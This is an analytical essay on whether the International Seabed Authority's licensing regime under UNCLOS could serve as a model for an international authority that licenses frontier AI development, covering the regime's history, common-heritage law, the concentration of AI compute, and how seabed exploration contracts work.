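# Licensing AI development through an international authority: the seabed regime as a model

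## The seabed regime and the argument for copying it

The International Seabed Authority (the Authority), an intergovernmental organisation in Kingston, Jamaica, controls mining in the Area, the legal term for the seabed, ocean floor and subsoil beyond the limits of national jurisdiction. No state owns the Area or its minerals, but the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) allows the Authority to give a company the exclusive right to explore or mine part of it. UNCLOS also requires the Authority to arrange for all of humanity to share in the proceeds. According to *The Area and the Role of the International Seabed Authority* (Jaeckel, 2024), no other international organisation has the job of managing a resource.

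A similar body might license the companies that develop artificial intelligence. A few companies in a few countries build the most capable AI systems, and most governments depend on systems they can neither build nor inspect. In the 1960s some diplomats feared a similar outcome on the ocean floor. The later treaty allows companies to mine for profit but requires them to pay something to everybody else. Anyone who wants the profits of AI spread more widely, or wants its developers to need international permission, can cite the Authority as proof that states have agreed to such an arrangement at least once.

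### From Pardo's speech to the Authority

On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, addressed a General Assembly committee about the wealth of the deep seabed (UN General Assembly, *First Committee, 1515th Meeting*, 1967). Much of his speech concerned manganese nodules, potato-shaped lumps of metal that lie on the ocean floor at depths of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 metres. Relying on a book by John Mero, Pardo said the nodules of the Pacific alone held 7.9 billion tons of copper, enough for 6,000 years at the 1960 rate of consumption, compared with 40 years for the known reserves on land. Mero also expected mining to be profitable. He put the cost of mining, shipping and processing at about $28.50 a ton, and the value of the recoverable metal at $40 to $100.

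Pardo complained that the law of the time favoured whoever had the technology. He predicted a scramble for the ocean floor larger than the colonial scramble for Africa and Asia, after which "the strong would get stronger, the rich richer". He also read out a US congressman's objection that there was no reason to rush and that new legal barriers might deter investors before anyone had developed the ability to mine. Pardo replied that governments should consider international control before events took an irreversible course.

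Pardo quoted an expert named Christy, who wanted the United Nations to take jurisdiction over seabed resources. Christy's authority would protect the exclusive rights of entrepreneurs, charge them taxes, rent or royalties, and distribute the revenue in some acceptable way. This is already the licensing model in outline. Egede and Charles (2021) recount in *Common Heritage of Mankind and the Deep Seabed Area beyond National Jurisdiction* that Pardo preferred a separate agency that would act as a trustee. He doubted that the technologically advanced states would accept control by the General Assembly, where small states have the same vote as large ones. Egede and Charles also note that others had discussed the idea before him, and that he overestimated how soon mining would begin.

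In 1970 the UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions. The declaration made the seabed beyond national jurisdiction (the Area) and its resources the common heritage of mankind, a principle under which nobody may own the resource and states manage it together for everyone's benefit. It also called for a treaty "of a universal character" to set up the international machinery and ensure that states shared the benefits equitably.

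The treaty, UNCLOS, opened for signature at Montego Bay, Jamaica, in 1982, with the seabed regime in its Part XI. It did not come into force until 16 November 1994. A few months earlier, states had adopted a second treaty, the 1994 Agreement, which rewrote Part XI to meet the objections of industrialised countries. The Authority came into being that year, 27 years after Pardo's speech.

### Who decides what

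Every party to UNCLOS is automatically a member of the Authority. Kyrgyzstan joined on 20 September 2025 and Cambodia on 6 February 2026, according to the International Seabed Authority's *New members of the Authority* (2026). Ocean Mining Intel's *Four States Strengthen Support for the Legal Framework* lists Kyrgyzstan as the 170th member state, which makes Cambodia the 171st. The European Union is also a member, bringing the total to 172, but the United States is not.

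All members sit in the Assembly, which the International Seabed Authority's *Participation of Member States in Meetings of ISA Organs* (2024) describes as the supreme organ, with the power to set general policy and approve the budget. The Assembly also elects the Council and gives final approval to the mining rules the Council adopts. Many members do not attend its meetings. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a news service that follows environmental diplomacy, counted 85 member states at the Assembly of July 2026, about half of those entitled to attend (*2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority*, 2026).

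The Council does most of the governing. Its 36 members serve four-year terms and come from five groups. Group A consists of major consumers or importers of the minerals found in the Area, and Group B of the states that have invested most in seabed mining. Group C consists of major exporters of the same minerals, which stand to lose from a new source of supply. Group D is for developing states with special interests, such as island states, and Group E balances the regions. The International Seabed Authority's *Decision of the Assembly of the ISA regarding to the election* (2026) filled the seats falling vacant for 2027 to 2030, with Italy and Russia taking places in Group A. Under the agreed regional allocation, African states have ten seats and Asia-Pacific states have nine.

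A third body, the Legal and Technical Commission, examines applications for mining rights. The Council elects its 41 members. To apply, a company needs a sponsoring state, a member that vouches for it and must see that it obeys the rules. The Commission reviews the company's plan of work, the Council decides whether to grant access, and the Authority signs a contract with the company. The Commission then supervises the work and assesses its effect on the environment. A Finance Committee advises on the Authority's finances. A small Secretariat handles administration under the Secretary-General, Leticia Carvalho of Brazil, who took office in January 2025. UNCLOS also provides for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining arm, which has not mined anything yet. Disputes go to a special chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg.

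Two unusual features of this design matter to anyone who would copy it. First, the Authority's regulations bind every member, with no opt-out, which Jaeckel calls highly unusual for an international organisation. Second, power is concentrated in the Council. Jaeckel traces this to the renegotiation that produced the 1994 Agreement, and doubts that 36 states are the right body to decide for humankind as a whole. Her doubt is fair, but Pardo had seen the opposite difficulty, that states with the technology will not submit to a body in which they can always be outvoted. An AI authority built the same way would presumably reserve seats for the states that make the chips and host the developers, and would face Jaeckel's objection.

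### Frontier AI and who builds it

An AI model is a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Developers train the largest general-purpose models on enormous collections of text, images and code, then improve them by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success. The model stores what it learns as a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The best of them can now hold a fluent conversation, write working software and reason about mathematics and science at an expert level.

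To make a frontier model, a developer needs compute, data, training methods, and engineers who know how to combine them. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs the model, and it comes from thousands of specialised chips housed in data centres. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) adds that access to existing frontier models increasingly helps developers produce the next ones, which gives the leading developers a further advantage. The General Assembly established the panel in 2025, and its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. When the United Nations (2026) released the panel's preliminary report in July 2026, it explained that the panel's job is to give governments a shared body of evidence on AI.

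The panel's figures show how few countries are involved. In 2025, the United States hosted 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China hosted 15%, and the rest of the world hosted 10%. Institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models that year, those in China 35, and those elsewhere 13. China therefore had about a third of the notable models with 15% of the compute, so a country's share of compute is only a rough guide to what its developers can do with it. The compute figures also omit unidentified clusters and count machines by location, though their users may be elsewhere.

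Private companies produced 91% of the notable models, so they largely control decisions about training data, safeguards and the release of new capabilities. Executives from three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined the heads of government at the G7 summit in France in June 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

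The supply chain behind the chips is even more concentrated. At several steps one company holds 80% or more of the world market: ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan for the manufacture of the most advanced chips, and NVIDIA in the United States for their design. Echoing Pardo's concerns, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concludes that firms in such a market can charge high prices for what only they can supply, and that countries relying on foreign models may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards.

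### The argument in five premises

The case for copying the seabed regime is an argument by analogy. Spelled out, it needs five premises.

1. The resource is shared. States have declared that the minerals of the Area are the common heritage of mankind, so a company that takes them is taking something that belongs in some sense to everyone. Chips and model weights have owners. An advocate of the analogy has to say what it is about AI that humanity holds in common, and the writings and images on which the models train are one candidate.

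2. Rights to it can be allocated. The Authority can draw a line around a stretch of ocean floor and keep every other miner out. A licence of this sort is a concession: it gives its holder an exclusive right to part of something scarce. Many other licences are permits, which allow an activity on conditions, usually of safety, and exclude nobody who meets them. It is not obvious what the plots would be if someone tried to divide AI development into concessions.

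3. Proceeds can be collected and shared. Members of the Authority must agree on what a miner owes and on how to divide the money among countries. With AI there is probably a great deal to collect, if the panel is right about the pricing power of the leading firms, but an authority would still have to decide which profits count as coming from the shared resource.

4. States will consent. An international authority has power over a company only because states have accepted the treaty behind it. The United States has stayed out of UNCLOS, and it is also where three quarters of the compute in the panel's count is located. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for government access to new frontier models before their release, and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing, as Tanner and colleagues note. China is promoting an organisation of its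 own, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed the agreement to establish it.

5. Unlicensed activity can be detected and stopped. Otherwise a holdout, meaning a state or company that stays outside the regime, can simply do what the others pay to do. The narrow supply chain for chips is encouraging here, since it leaves a regulator only a few suppliers to watch. Released model weights are a much harder problem, because a developer that has published them can neither monitor their use nor take them back.

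The premises depend on one another. The duty to share money with countries that did none of the work follows most naturally from the first. If the resource was never common property, the payment looks like an ordinary tax, and states would need another reason to levy it internationally. The fifth supports the second and fourth, because an exclusive right is worth little if outsiders can ignore it, and a government has less reason to bind its own companies if foreign rivals are not bound. A safety permit, however, would need only the last two premises.

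The model itself also has a difficulty, since nobody has yet mined the Area commercially under it. The Authority has issued regulations for exploration, beginning with nodules in 2000, but at their July 2026 meeting its members were still negotiating the exploitation regulations, which would govern commercial mining. By then 46 countries wanted a moratorium or precautionary pause, as the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported, while others complained of delay. At the same meeting, the chair of the Legal and Technical Commission said that many contractors were spending far less on exploration than they had projected. The contractors attribute this to the lack of exploitation regulations.

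The seabed regime offers much better evidence for some of the premises than for others. It shows that nearly all states can agree to call a resource common, and that an international body can grant exclusive rights to look for minerals. But it has only plans for sharing the proceeds of mining, because there have been no proceeds, and the Authority has never had to police an established industry.

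The timing also differs. Pardo wanted rules in place before mining began. Mining did not begin as soon as he expected, so states could negotiate for decades without an industry growing up in the meantime. AI developers are already in business, and by the panel's count more than a billion people use conversational AI every week. An authority for AI would have to impose its terms on companies that have been operating without them.

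## What makes a resource the common heritage of mankind, and whether AI is one

Whether AI contains anything that humanity holds in common, as the first premise requires, depends on what makes a resource common in law.

Lawyers usually define the common heritage of mankind by five elements. Nobody may appropriate the resource, states manage it together, everyone shares in the benefits, all use is peaceful, and each generation preserves it for the next. Most of these elements appear in Part XI of UNCLOS, in *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*. Article 136 makes the Area and its resources common heritage. Article 137 forbids any state, company or person to appropriate part of the Area, and it vests all rights in the resources in "mankind as a whole", on whose behalf the Authority acts. Miners may sell minerals only after recovering them under the Authority's rules, and states must not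 recognise the title of a miner who ignores those rules.

Article 140 requires that mining benefit all of mankind, including people in landlocked countries, with particular regard for developing states and for peoples without self-government. It also requires the Authority to share the financial and other economic benefits. Article 141 restricts the Area to peaceful uses. Articles 136 to 149 do not mention later generations, although article 145 requires the Authority to make rules that protect the marine environment and conserve the Area's natural resources.

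### Other things that nobody owns

Common heritage is easy to confuse with other ideas, such as being unowned. An unowned thing, like a shell on a beach, belongs to whoever picks it up. If seabed nodules were unowned, the company with the best ships would own whatever it could lift, which is roughly what Pardo feared.

High-seas fisheries are an open-access commons. No state can own the high seas, but boats from any country may fish there, subject to any conservation rules their governments have accepted. The crew keeps the catch and owes other countries nothing for it. The usual worry is overfishing, because each crew gains the full value of another haul but bears only a small part of the loss from depleting the stock. A seabed miner, by contrast, must get permission before mining and make a payment afterwards.

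The *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), usually called the Moon Agreement, uses both "common heritage of mankind" and a similar phrase from space law, "province of all mankind". Article 4 applies "province" to an activity, the "exploration and use of the moon", while article 11 applies "common heritage" to a thing, the Moon itself and its natural resources. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids states to claim territory in space, has only the "province" wording. Under that treaty, a state may explore space without asking anyone's permission and should do so for the benefit of all countries, but there is no common owner for it to pay.

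In economics, a public good is one that is neither rival nor excludable. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, which is true of a tuna but not of Pythagoras's theorem. A good is excludable if someone can, at a reasonable cost, keep other people from using it. A cinema seat is excludable, but the beam of a lighthouse is not, since every passing ship can see it. A good can also have one property without the other. Fish on the high seas are rival, but it is hard to keep people from catching them, while a film on a subscription service is excludable even though any number of people can watch it.

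Common heritage is a legal status, so states could in principle confer it on any of these things. But an exclusive licence makes sense only for something rival. Nodules are rival because a company that clears a field leaves none for the next, and an exclusive right stops two companies from racing to mine the same field. Keeping people away from something that is not rival creates scarcity, so an authority would need some other reason for doing so.

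### The Moon Agreement

The Moon ought to be an easy case of common heritage, because it lies outside every state's jurisdiction, nobody made it, and any ice or metal one user takes is unavailable to others. Article 11 of the Moon Agreement forbids any state, organisation or person to own the surface, the subsurface or natural resources "in place". That wording leaves some doubt about who owns ore that a company has dug out, although any such mining must fit the purposes of a future international regime. The parties promised to set up that regime when exploitation "is about to become feasible". Its purposes include orderly development, rational management and an equitable sharing of benefits, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that helped to explore the Moon. Article 140 of UNCLOS makes no such allowance for explorers.

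UNCLOS created a body to act for mankind, whereas the parties to the Moon Agreement only promised to negotiate one. Under Article 11 of that agreement, the common heritage principle "finds its expression in the provisions of this Agreement", so on the Moon the principle means whatever the parties have written down, and they left most of the terms for later.

Few states have joined the Moon Agreement. It came into force in July 1984, after five ratifications, and the United Nations' treaty record for the *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* lists 17 parties, among them Australia, Mexico, the Netherlands and Pakistan. France and India signed but never ratified it. Saudi Arabia joined in 2012 and withdrew with effect from January 2024. The United States, Russia and China have neither signed nor joined. By comparison, the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's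 *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025) lists 116 parties to the Outer Space Treaty at the start of 2025.

LegaCarta's *Agreement governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, an entry in a database of treaties, attributes the absence of the United States and Russia from the treaty mainly to the common heritage clause. This is easy to believe of the United States, whose negotiators rejected a Soviet proposal in the 1960s to make space a commons in which nobody could own anything, as The Space Review recounts. That proposal makes the explanation more surprising for Russia, but a government can oppose private ownership in space and still not want an international body to divide up the proceeds.

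The United States instead passed a law in 2015 giving American citizens and companies the right to recover and use space resources commercially, according to the European Space Policy Institute's *Executive Brief No. 40*. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. In his April 2020 executive order, *Encouraging International Support for the Recovery and Use of Space Resources*, President Trump declared that the United States does not view space as "a global commons". A White House adviser, quoted in the Office of Space Commerce's *President Signs Executive Order on Space Resource Utilization*, noted that only 17 of the 95 members of the UN space committee had ratified the Moon Agreement in four decades.

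Goehring (2021), in *Why Isn't Outer Space a Global Commons*, objects that "global commons" has more than one legitimate meaning and that the US order causes confusion by ignoring this. He has a point. The United States accepts the Outer Space Treaty, which lets every state explore space freely, so the order presumably rejects common ownership, not open access.

Later in 2020 the United States and several partners signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon and other bodies. Signatories affirm that extracting resources does not inherently amount to the national appropriation that the Outer Space Treaty forbids. On that reading, a mining company can get title under its own country's law, with no international licence and no payment to other states. Vietnam became the 78th signatory in October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*).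 The comparison with 17 parties somewhat overstates support for the Accords, because they are a political commitment and signing them is easier for a government than ratifying a treaty.

The Moon Agreement still has defenders. Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) consider most of the criticism unjustified, and note that almost all of it concerns article 11 and its apparent effect on property rights. They argue that agreed rules would prevent conflict and attract the large investments lunar mining needs. Investors do want secure title, but the governments closest to mining the Moon seem to think national law can provide it. According to the United Nations' transcript *Outer Space*, a speaker at a session of the UN committee's Legal Subcommittee, apparently the American delegate, called the present framework effective and saw no need for further binding agreements.

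A resource can have all the right natural features, and a treaty can call it common heritage, while the states able to exploit it still act as if it were not. The natural features may make agreement easier, but the principle has force only if those states consent to it. This is discouraging for AI, which has fewer of these features.

### The layers of AI

"AI" covers too many things for a single answer, so the table shows whether each of five layers is rival, excludable, and outside national jurisdiction. Jurisdiction matters because states can declare something common fairly easily when no government already controls it. The table includes nodules for comparison.

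| Layer | Rival? | Excludable? | Outside national jurisdiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodules in the Area | Yes | Yes, if states enforce the Authority's contracts | Yes |
| Scientific knowledge | No | Only by secrecy or patent | Published ideas have no location, but patents are national |
| Training data | No | Partly | No |
| Chips | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model weights | No | Yes, until someone releases them | No, while a developer holds them |
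| The world's tolerance for risk | Yes, in a sense | Hardly | Yes, since the harm can cross any border |

Any number of developers can use the same piece of scientific knowledge at once, such as a theorem or a published training method. Someone who wants to stop others from using an idea has to hide it or patent it. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes how the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented the obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and hid them for more than three generations to protect their business. The instrument spread only after a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, devised a similar one and demonstrated it publicly in 1723. An AI developer can also keep a training method secret until somebody else finds it, but once an idea is public, an authority has no reason to ration it.

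In *Artificial Intelligence as a Common Heritage of Mankind* (2023), Dennis Khong and Su Wai Mon, two legal scholars in Malaysia, propose treating the basic components of AI as an intellectual commons. They would free certain AI technologies from intellectual property rights so that more people could experiment and build useful applications, and they discuss open-access and open-data licences as possible tools. Although they use the vocabulary of the seabed regime, their proposal is close to the opposite of a seabed concession, because such licences are open to everyone while the International Seabed Authority's contracts give miners exclusive rights.

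Economics supports sharing things that are not rival, since another user takes nothing away from existing users. The standard reply is that somebody has to pay for the work, and exclusive rights are one way of getting paid. That is a weak argument against freeing old mathematics but a considerably stronger one against freeing a model that was very expensive to train. Sharing also raises safety concerns, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who favour wide sharing, accept that some knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses may need restrictions.

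**Training data.** A model can learn from a novel without stopping anyone else from reading it, so text and images are not rival in the ordinary sense. But a website can put its text behind a paywall, and authors have copyright under national laws. The General Assembly's 1970 declaration concerned minerals that had no recognised owner, whereas a similar declaration about the world's writing would affect millions of people who own some of it. Many of them would rather be paid directly than have a share in a fund for humanity. Data can also deteriorate. If poor machine-written text crowds out human writing, later developers will have a worse collection to learn from, which is at least a little like overfishing.

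Economically, chips are the part of AI most like seabed nodules, because two developers cannot both use the same chip at full capacity at once. But companies make and own chips, which sit in data centres on some state's territory. More factories would also produce more chips, so the stock is fixed only if governments agree on quotas for compute.

Location matters a great deal under UNCLOS. If mining in the Area may also exploit resources inside a coastal state's jurisdiction, article 142 requires that state's prior consent. Every chip in a data centre on land is likewise within a state's jurisdiction. Even a data centre on the Moon would be, since under article 12 of the Moon Agreement states keep jurisdiction over the equipment and facilities they place there.

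Model weights are not rival, because copying the file leaves the original intact. A developer that keeps them on its own servers can exclude everyone else and charge for access, but it loses that power once it releases them. Declaring weights common heritage would amount to confiscating them if they were secret, and would change very little if they had been released, because everybody can already use them.

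The world's tolerance for risk is the least obvious candidate for common heritage and in some ways the best. Suppose ten developers each run an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If governments were willing to accept no more than 5%, each of the ten could run a risk of only about 0.5%, and an eleventh developer could start only if the others reduced their risk further. Tolerance for risk is rival in this sense, much as the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide is. It is also hard to stop a developer from using it, because a developer can endanger people in other countries without asking them.

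The arithmetic is simpler than the reality, because nobody can measure the chance of an AI disaster to within half a percentage point, and the chances are not independent if several developers use similar methods or copy one another's mistakes. Governments also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, whereas a quantity of nodules can be measured the same way in every country. Nor does a limit on risk need the idea of common heritage to justify it. People object to strangers endangering them whether or not they jointly own anything, and a state can agree to a safety permit on that ground alone. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention the imposition of risk among several arguments they leave undeveloped, and suggest that developers might owe compensation to those exposed, which is different from owing them a share in the proceeds of a common resource.

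### The debt to shared knowledge

None of the layers, then, is a good match for the nodules. The best remaining argument is based on what developers owe to the people whose work they built on, not on a common resource inside AI. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh develop it as part of a broader case that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including AI.

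They offer five arguments for this claim. Four concern human rights, the benefits of wide sharing, the unfairness of birthplace deciding people's prospects, and the injustice of the present world economy. Those four would apply even if AI did not build on the work of earlier inventors. The remaining argument, which they call the global tree of knowledge, is closest to the idea of common heritage because it concerns where the technology comes from.

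Every invention builds on ideas, data and methods that people have accumulated over millennia. Einstein built on Newton's work, and AI developers rely on the logic of Leibniz and Boole. No person, firm or country could have produced this stock of knowledge alone. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe science as a practice that continues across generations for a common purpose. They take from the sociologist Robert Merton the norm that those who draw on the shared stock of knowledge should add to it. By that norm, AI developers owe something back because they draw on it heavily. If publishing their findings would be dangerous or insufficient, they should contribute in other ways, by providing useful services or investing their returns in people's health and education.

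The argument also applies to people alive today, because AI depends on teachers, miners of rare earths, transport workers and the taxpayers who fund universities. Many of them receive wages, and AI companies pay taxes, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that these payments fully reimburse everyone who contributed. They hold that sharing the benefits widely is the best practical way to make up the difference.

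The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected to arguments of this kind. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street for a day. He argued that someone who has enjoyed the broadcasts from his window does not owe the neighbours a day of his own, because he had not asked for the benefit and could hardly avoid it. On this view, an engineer born into a world full of free mathematics owes nothing for using it.

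Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the man at the window benefits passively, whereas AI developers seek out public knowledge and process it on an industrial scale to sell the result. They add that keeping knowledge available takes a great deal of collective effort, much of it publicly funded. This seems a good answer as far as it goes, because a man who recorded the broadcasts and sold them would have a weaker case against contributing.

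However, the argument from shared knowledge, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend it, shows only that developers should contribute, not that an international authority may make them. Nozick was writing about obligations that other people may enforce by coercion. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh observe that fairness could require a contribution even where it would be wrong to force anyone to make it, and they acknowledge that coercive enforcement without explicit consent is much more controversial than the duty itself. This distinction is crucial for licensing because an authority that can refuse a licence or close down an unlicensed developer is coercive.

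The argument also may not cover everyone. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider farmers, fishers, young children and people on remote islands, who may have contributed little to AI. One answer is that AI hardware is made from the Earth's natural resources, which everyone owns in common. Their more practical answer is that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so the best policy is to let everyone benefit.

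A farmer in landlocked Mali has a claim to the nodules on the seabed that doesn't depend on contribution, since neither she nor the mining company put them there. A claim to AI's benefits based on contribution is stronger for those who contributed more, and AI developers contributed a lot. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that some people may be owed more than others, but they reject the idea that developers are entitled to keep all the benefit.

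The argument also applies to any other transformative and beneficial technology, such as the steam engine, electricity or the semiconductor. This isn't a problem for Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who want the benefits of all such technologies to spread, but it would be for someone who wanted to derive an international licence from the debt to shared knowledge, because much of modern industry would then need one.

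### From a claim to a licence

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh treat the claim to benefit from a technology as distinct from a right to a say in how it is governed, though they think people probably have that right too in many cases. They do not try to derive a licence, and they call their position largely "mechanism agnostic". Depending on the technology, free or cheap products, public services, open models or a fund that distributes profits could each satisfy the claim. A developer that offered everyone a useful model at no charge might meet much of it without involving an international body.

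A claim to benefit from something can exist without a power to license it. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted in 1948, for example, gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. René Cassin, who helped to draft the declaration, regarded science as part of the common heritage of mankind, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh recount. The article also protects the material interests of authors in their scientific work. Nearly eighty years later, no international authority licenses scientists on the basis of Article 27, and nobody supposes that one could without a separate treaty.

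UNCLOS gives some idea of what an AI treaty would have to contain, starting with a definition of what it covers. UNCLOS defines the Area by geography, as the seabed beyond national jurisdiction. An AI treaty could not rely on a similar boundary. It would have to specify particular models, uses or an amount of compute, and someone would have to revise the definition as methods changed.

The treaty would then have to give a named body the power to act. Article 137 does this for the seabed by vesting the rights in mankind and appointing the Authority as mankind's agent. For AI, the treaty could leave chips and weights with their present owners and give that body power only over training or deploying certain models. That would be more modest than common ownership and probably more acceptable to the companies.

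The treaty would also have to set consequences for developing AI without a licence. On the seabed, states must refuse to recognise title to minerals taken outside the rules. Article 139 requires them to ensure that their own companies comply. A state that neglects this duty is liable for the resulting damage, but not for damage caused by a company it sponsored if it took all necessary and appropriate measures. An AI treaty could copy the duty to supervise almost word for word. Refusing to recognise title would be less useful, because a model works equally well whether or not foreign governments regard its owner as legitimate. States would have to deny unlicensed developers market access, chips or something else they need.

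Finally, if sharing the proceeds is part of the aim, the treaty would need a duty to do so, like the one in article 140. The claim that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh defend could help justify this duty. States can agree that AI developers owe something to everyone without pretending that AI is a natural resource. They could leave the ownership of AI unchanged, create the licensing power by consent, and cite the developers' debt to shared knowledge as their reason for spreading the money beyond the countries where the developers pay tax.

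## Allocating exclusive rights: how a seabed licence works and what an AI licence would grant

A treaty that created a licensing power for AI would still have to define what a licence gives its holder. The Authority has defined this in detail for seabed miners and has applied that definition since its first exploration contracts took effect in 2001.

### A seabed licence, step by step

The International Seabed Authority's exploration regulations (2013) set out the procedure for nodules. A company may begin by prospecting, for which it need only notify the Authority and promise to follow the rules. Several companies can prospect in the same place at once, and none of them acquires a right to the minerals. Exclusivity begins with an exploration contract. On land, a licence in most countries gives its holder the exclusive right to prospect, according to projectfinance.law's *New Rules For Undersea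 Mining*.

To get a contract, a company first needs a certificate from its sponsoring state, normally the state of which it is a national, accepting responsibility for it under UNCLOS. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, that state must sign as well. The company then pays a $500,000 fee to cover the cost of processing its application. The Authority refunds whatever it does not spend and can ask for at most 10% more. The company therefore pays almost nothing for exclusivity itself at this stage, though it would owe royalties if mining began.

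The application must cover a site large enough for two mines. The applicant divides the site into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and hands over its data on both. The Council, advised by the Legal and Technical Commission, picks one part to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing states, and the applicant gets the other. Because the applicant doesn't know which part it will keep, it has no reason to make one worse. The arrangement also gives poorer countries a site that somebody else has paid to survey. If nobody applies for the reserved part within 15 years, the original applicant may eventually ask for it, provided it offers the Enterprise a joint venture.

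The Commission examines applications in the order they arrive. It checks the applicant's finances, technical ability and record under any earlier contract. It also checks that the plan protects human safety and the marine environment, and that no installation will obstruct essential shipping lanes or busy fishing grounds. It cannot recommend a plan that overlaps another company's nodule contract. The regulations also limit how much seabed one state can hold, but the limit counts only plans that include exploitation. No such plans exist, so the limit has not restricted anyone yet.

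The Council's voting rule strongly favours the applicant. Under the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (Centre for International Law, 1994), the Council must approve a plan that the Commission recommends unless two-thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's voting chambers. One chamber, Group B, has four members and represents the states that have invested most in seabed mining. If everyone votes, two of those four members can save a plan that the other 34 members of the Council oppose. If the Council takes no decision within 60 days, the plan normally counts as approved.

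An exploration contract lasts 15 years. It gives the contractor the exclusive right to explore its area for nodules, and priority over other applicants when it wants to mine there. In return, the contractor must train the Authority's staff and people from developing countries. Secretary-General Carvalho said that programmes supported by the Authority have trained more than 1,000 people since 1994, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026).

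The contractor must also give up part of its area (relinquishment) as it learns where the best nodules are. It may start with up to 150,000 square kilometres, and it returns 20% of the original area by the end of the third year, another 10% by the end of the fifth and another 20% after the eighth. That leaves 75,000 square kilometres, about the size of Panama. A contractor that starts with 75,000 square kilometres or less can keep all of it.

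A contractor that is not ready to mine after 15 years can apply for extensions of up to five years each. The Council must grant one if the contractor has tried in good faith but could not finish its preparations for reasons beyond its control, or if economic conditions do not justify mining. These terms are so generous that the 15-year limit has had little effect. Six contracts from 2001 were due to end in 2016, but the Authority extended all six that year and again in 2021, and all six contractors applied for a further extension in 2026.

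Contractors must let the Authority's inspectors aboard their vessels, but in practice the Authority relies mostly on contractors' own reports, which they submit every year, and on a review every five years in which they take part. The reviews can run late. One covering a Belgian contractor's work up to January 2023 was still unfinished in January 2026. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the Secretary-General asked all the contractors that month whether anything had happened that might put them in breach of their obligations. All of them said no, but a contractor in breach would probably have given the same answer.

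The International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026) lists 31 exploration contracts in force at the end of January 2026, held by 21 contractors. Nineteen are for nodules, eight for sulphides (metal deposits that form around hot vents) and four for cobalt-rich crusts on underwater mountains. Seventeen of the nodule contracts are in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Chinese bodies hold five contracts, more than bodies from any other country. Seven of the nodule contracts are in reserved areas, sponsored by Nauru, Tonga, Kiribati, Singapore, the Cook Islands, Jamaica and China, which qualifies as a developing state.

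### Why the rules for mining are unfinished

None of the 31 contracts allows commercial mining, which must wait for the exploitation regulations. Work on these began in 2013, according to *ISA Draft Regulations for Exploitation* (Brekke, 2018), or in 2014, according to Metrio's *ISA Mining Code*. The Commission finished a full draft, *Draft regulations on exploitation of mineral resources in the Area* (International Seabed Authority, 2019), in March 2019.

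Seven years later, states were still negotiating. The draft they were considering in July 2026, the International Seabed Authority's *Draft regulations on exploitation of Mineral resources in the Area* (2026), is 335 pages long and has square brackets around much of the disputed wording. A contract would give its holder the exclusive right to mine for an initial term of at most "[30][20] years", with extensions of five or ten years. The draft has three alternatives for the term's start date.

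One substantive disagreement is over what it means for a state to have "effective control" of a company, which affects who must sponsor the company and whether it may use a reserved area. Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and Tonga Offshore Mining Limited hold two of the seven contracts in reserved areas. Both are subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose American arm has applied for US permits covering many of the same places, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). If a state controls a company by regulating it, Nauru probably controls NORI. If control depends on ownership and finance, that is much harder to argue. In July 2026 delegates favoured a "factual" test, based on how a company is actually run, but had not begun to negotiate the text.

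Control of a contractor can also change during a contract. UK Seabed Resources, which holds two nodule contracts, changed hands in 2025 when its Norwegian parent went bankrupt and Glomar Minerals took over. The British government agreed to remain the sponsor. An AI authority would have similar trouble with a developer whose headquarters, investors and data centres are in different countries.

Delegates are also trying to prevent monopolies. The draft would limit each contractor to 75,000 square kilometres for nodules, but a firm could avoid this limit by setting up subsidiaries under different sponsors. A working group has therefore proposed that the Commission examine the "concentration of control" by any state or entity. Most delegates supported a general rule like this. Some asked what counts as control by the applicant, and one wanted a separate assessment for each mineral.

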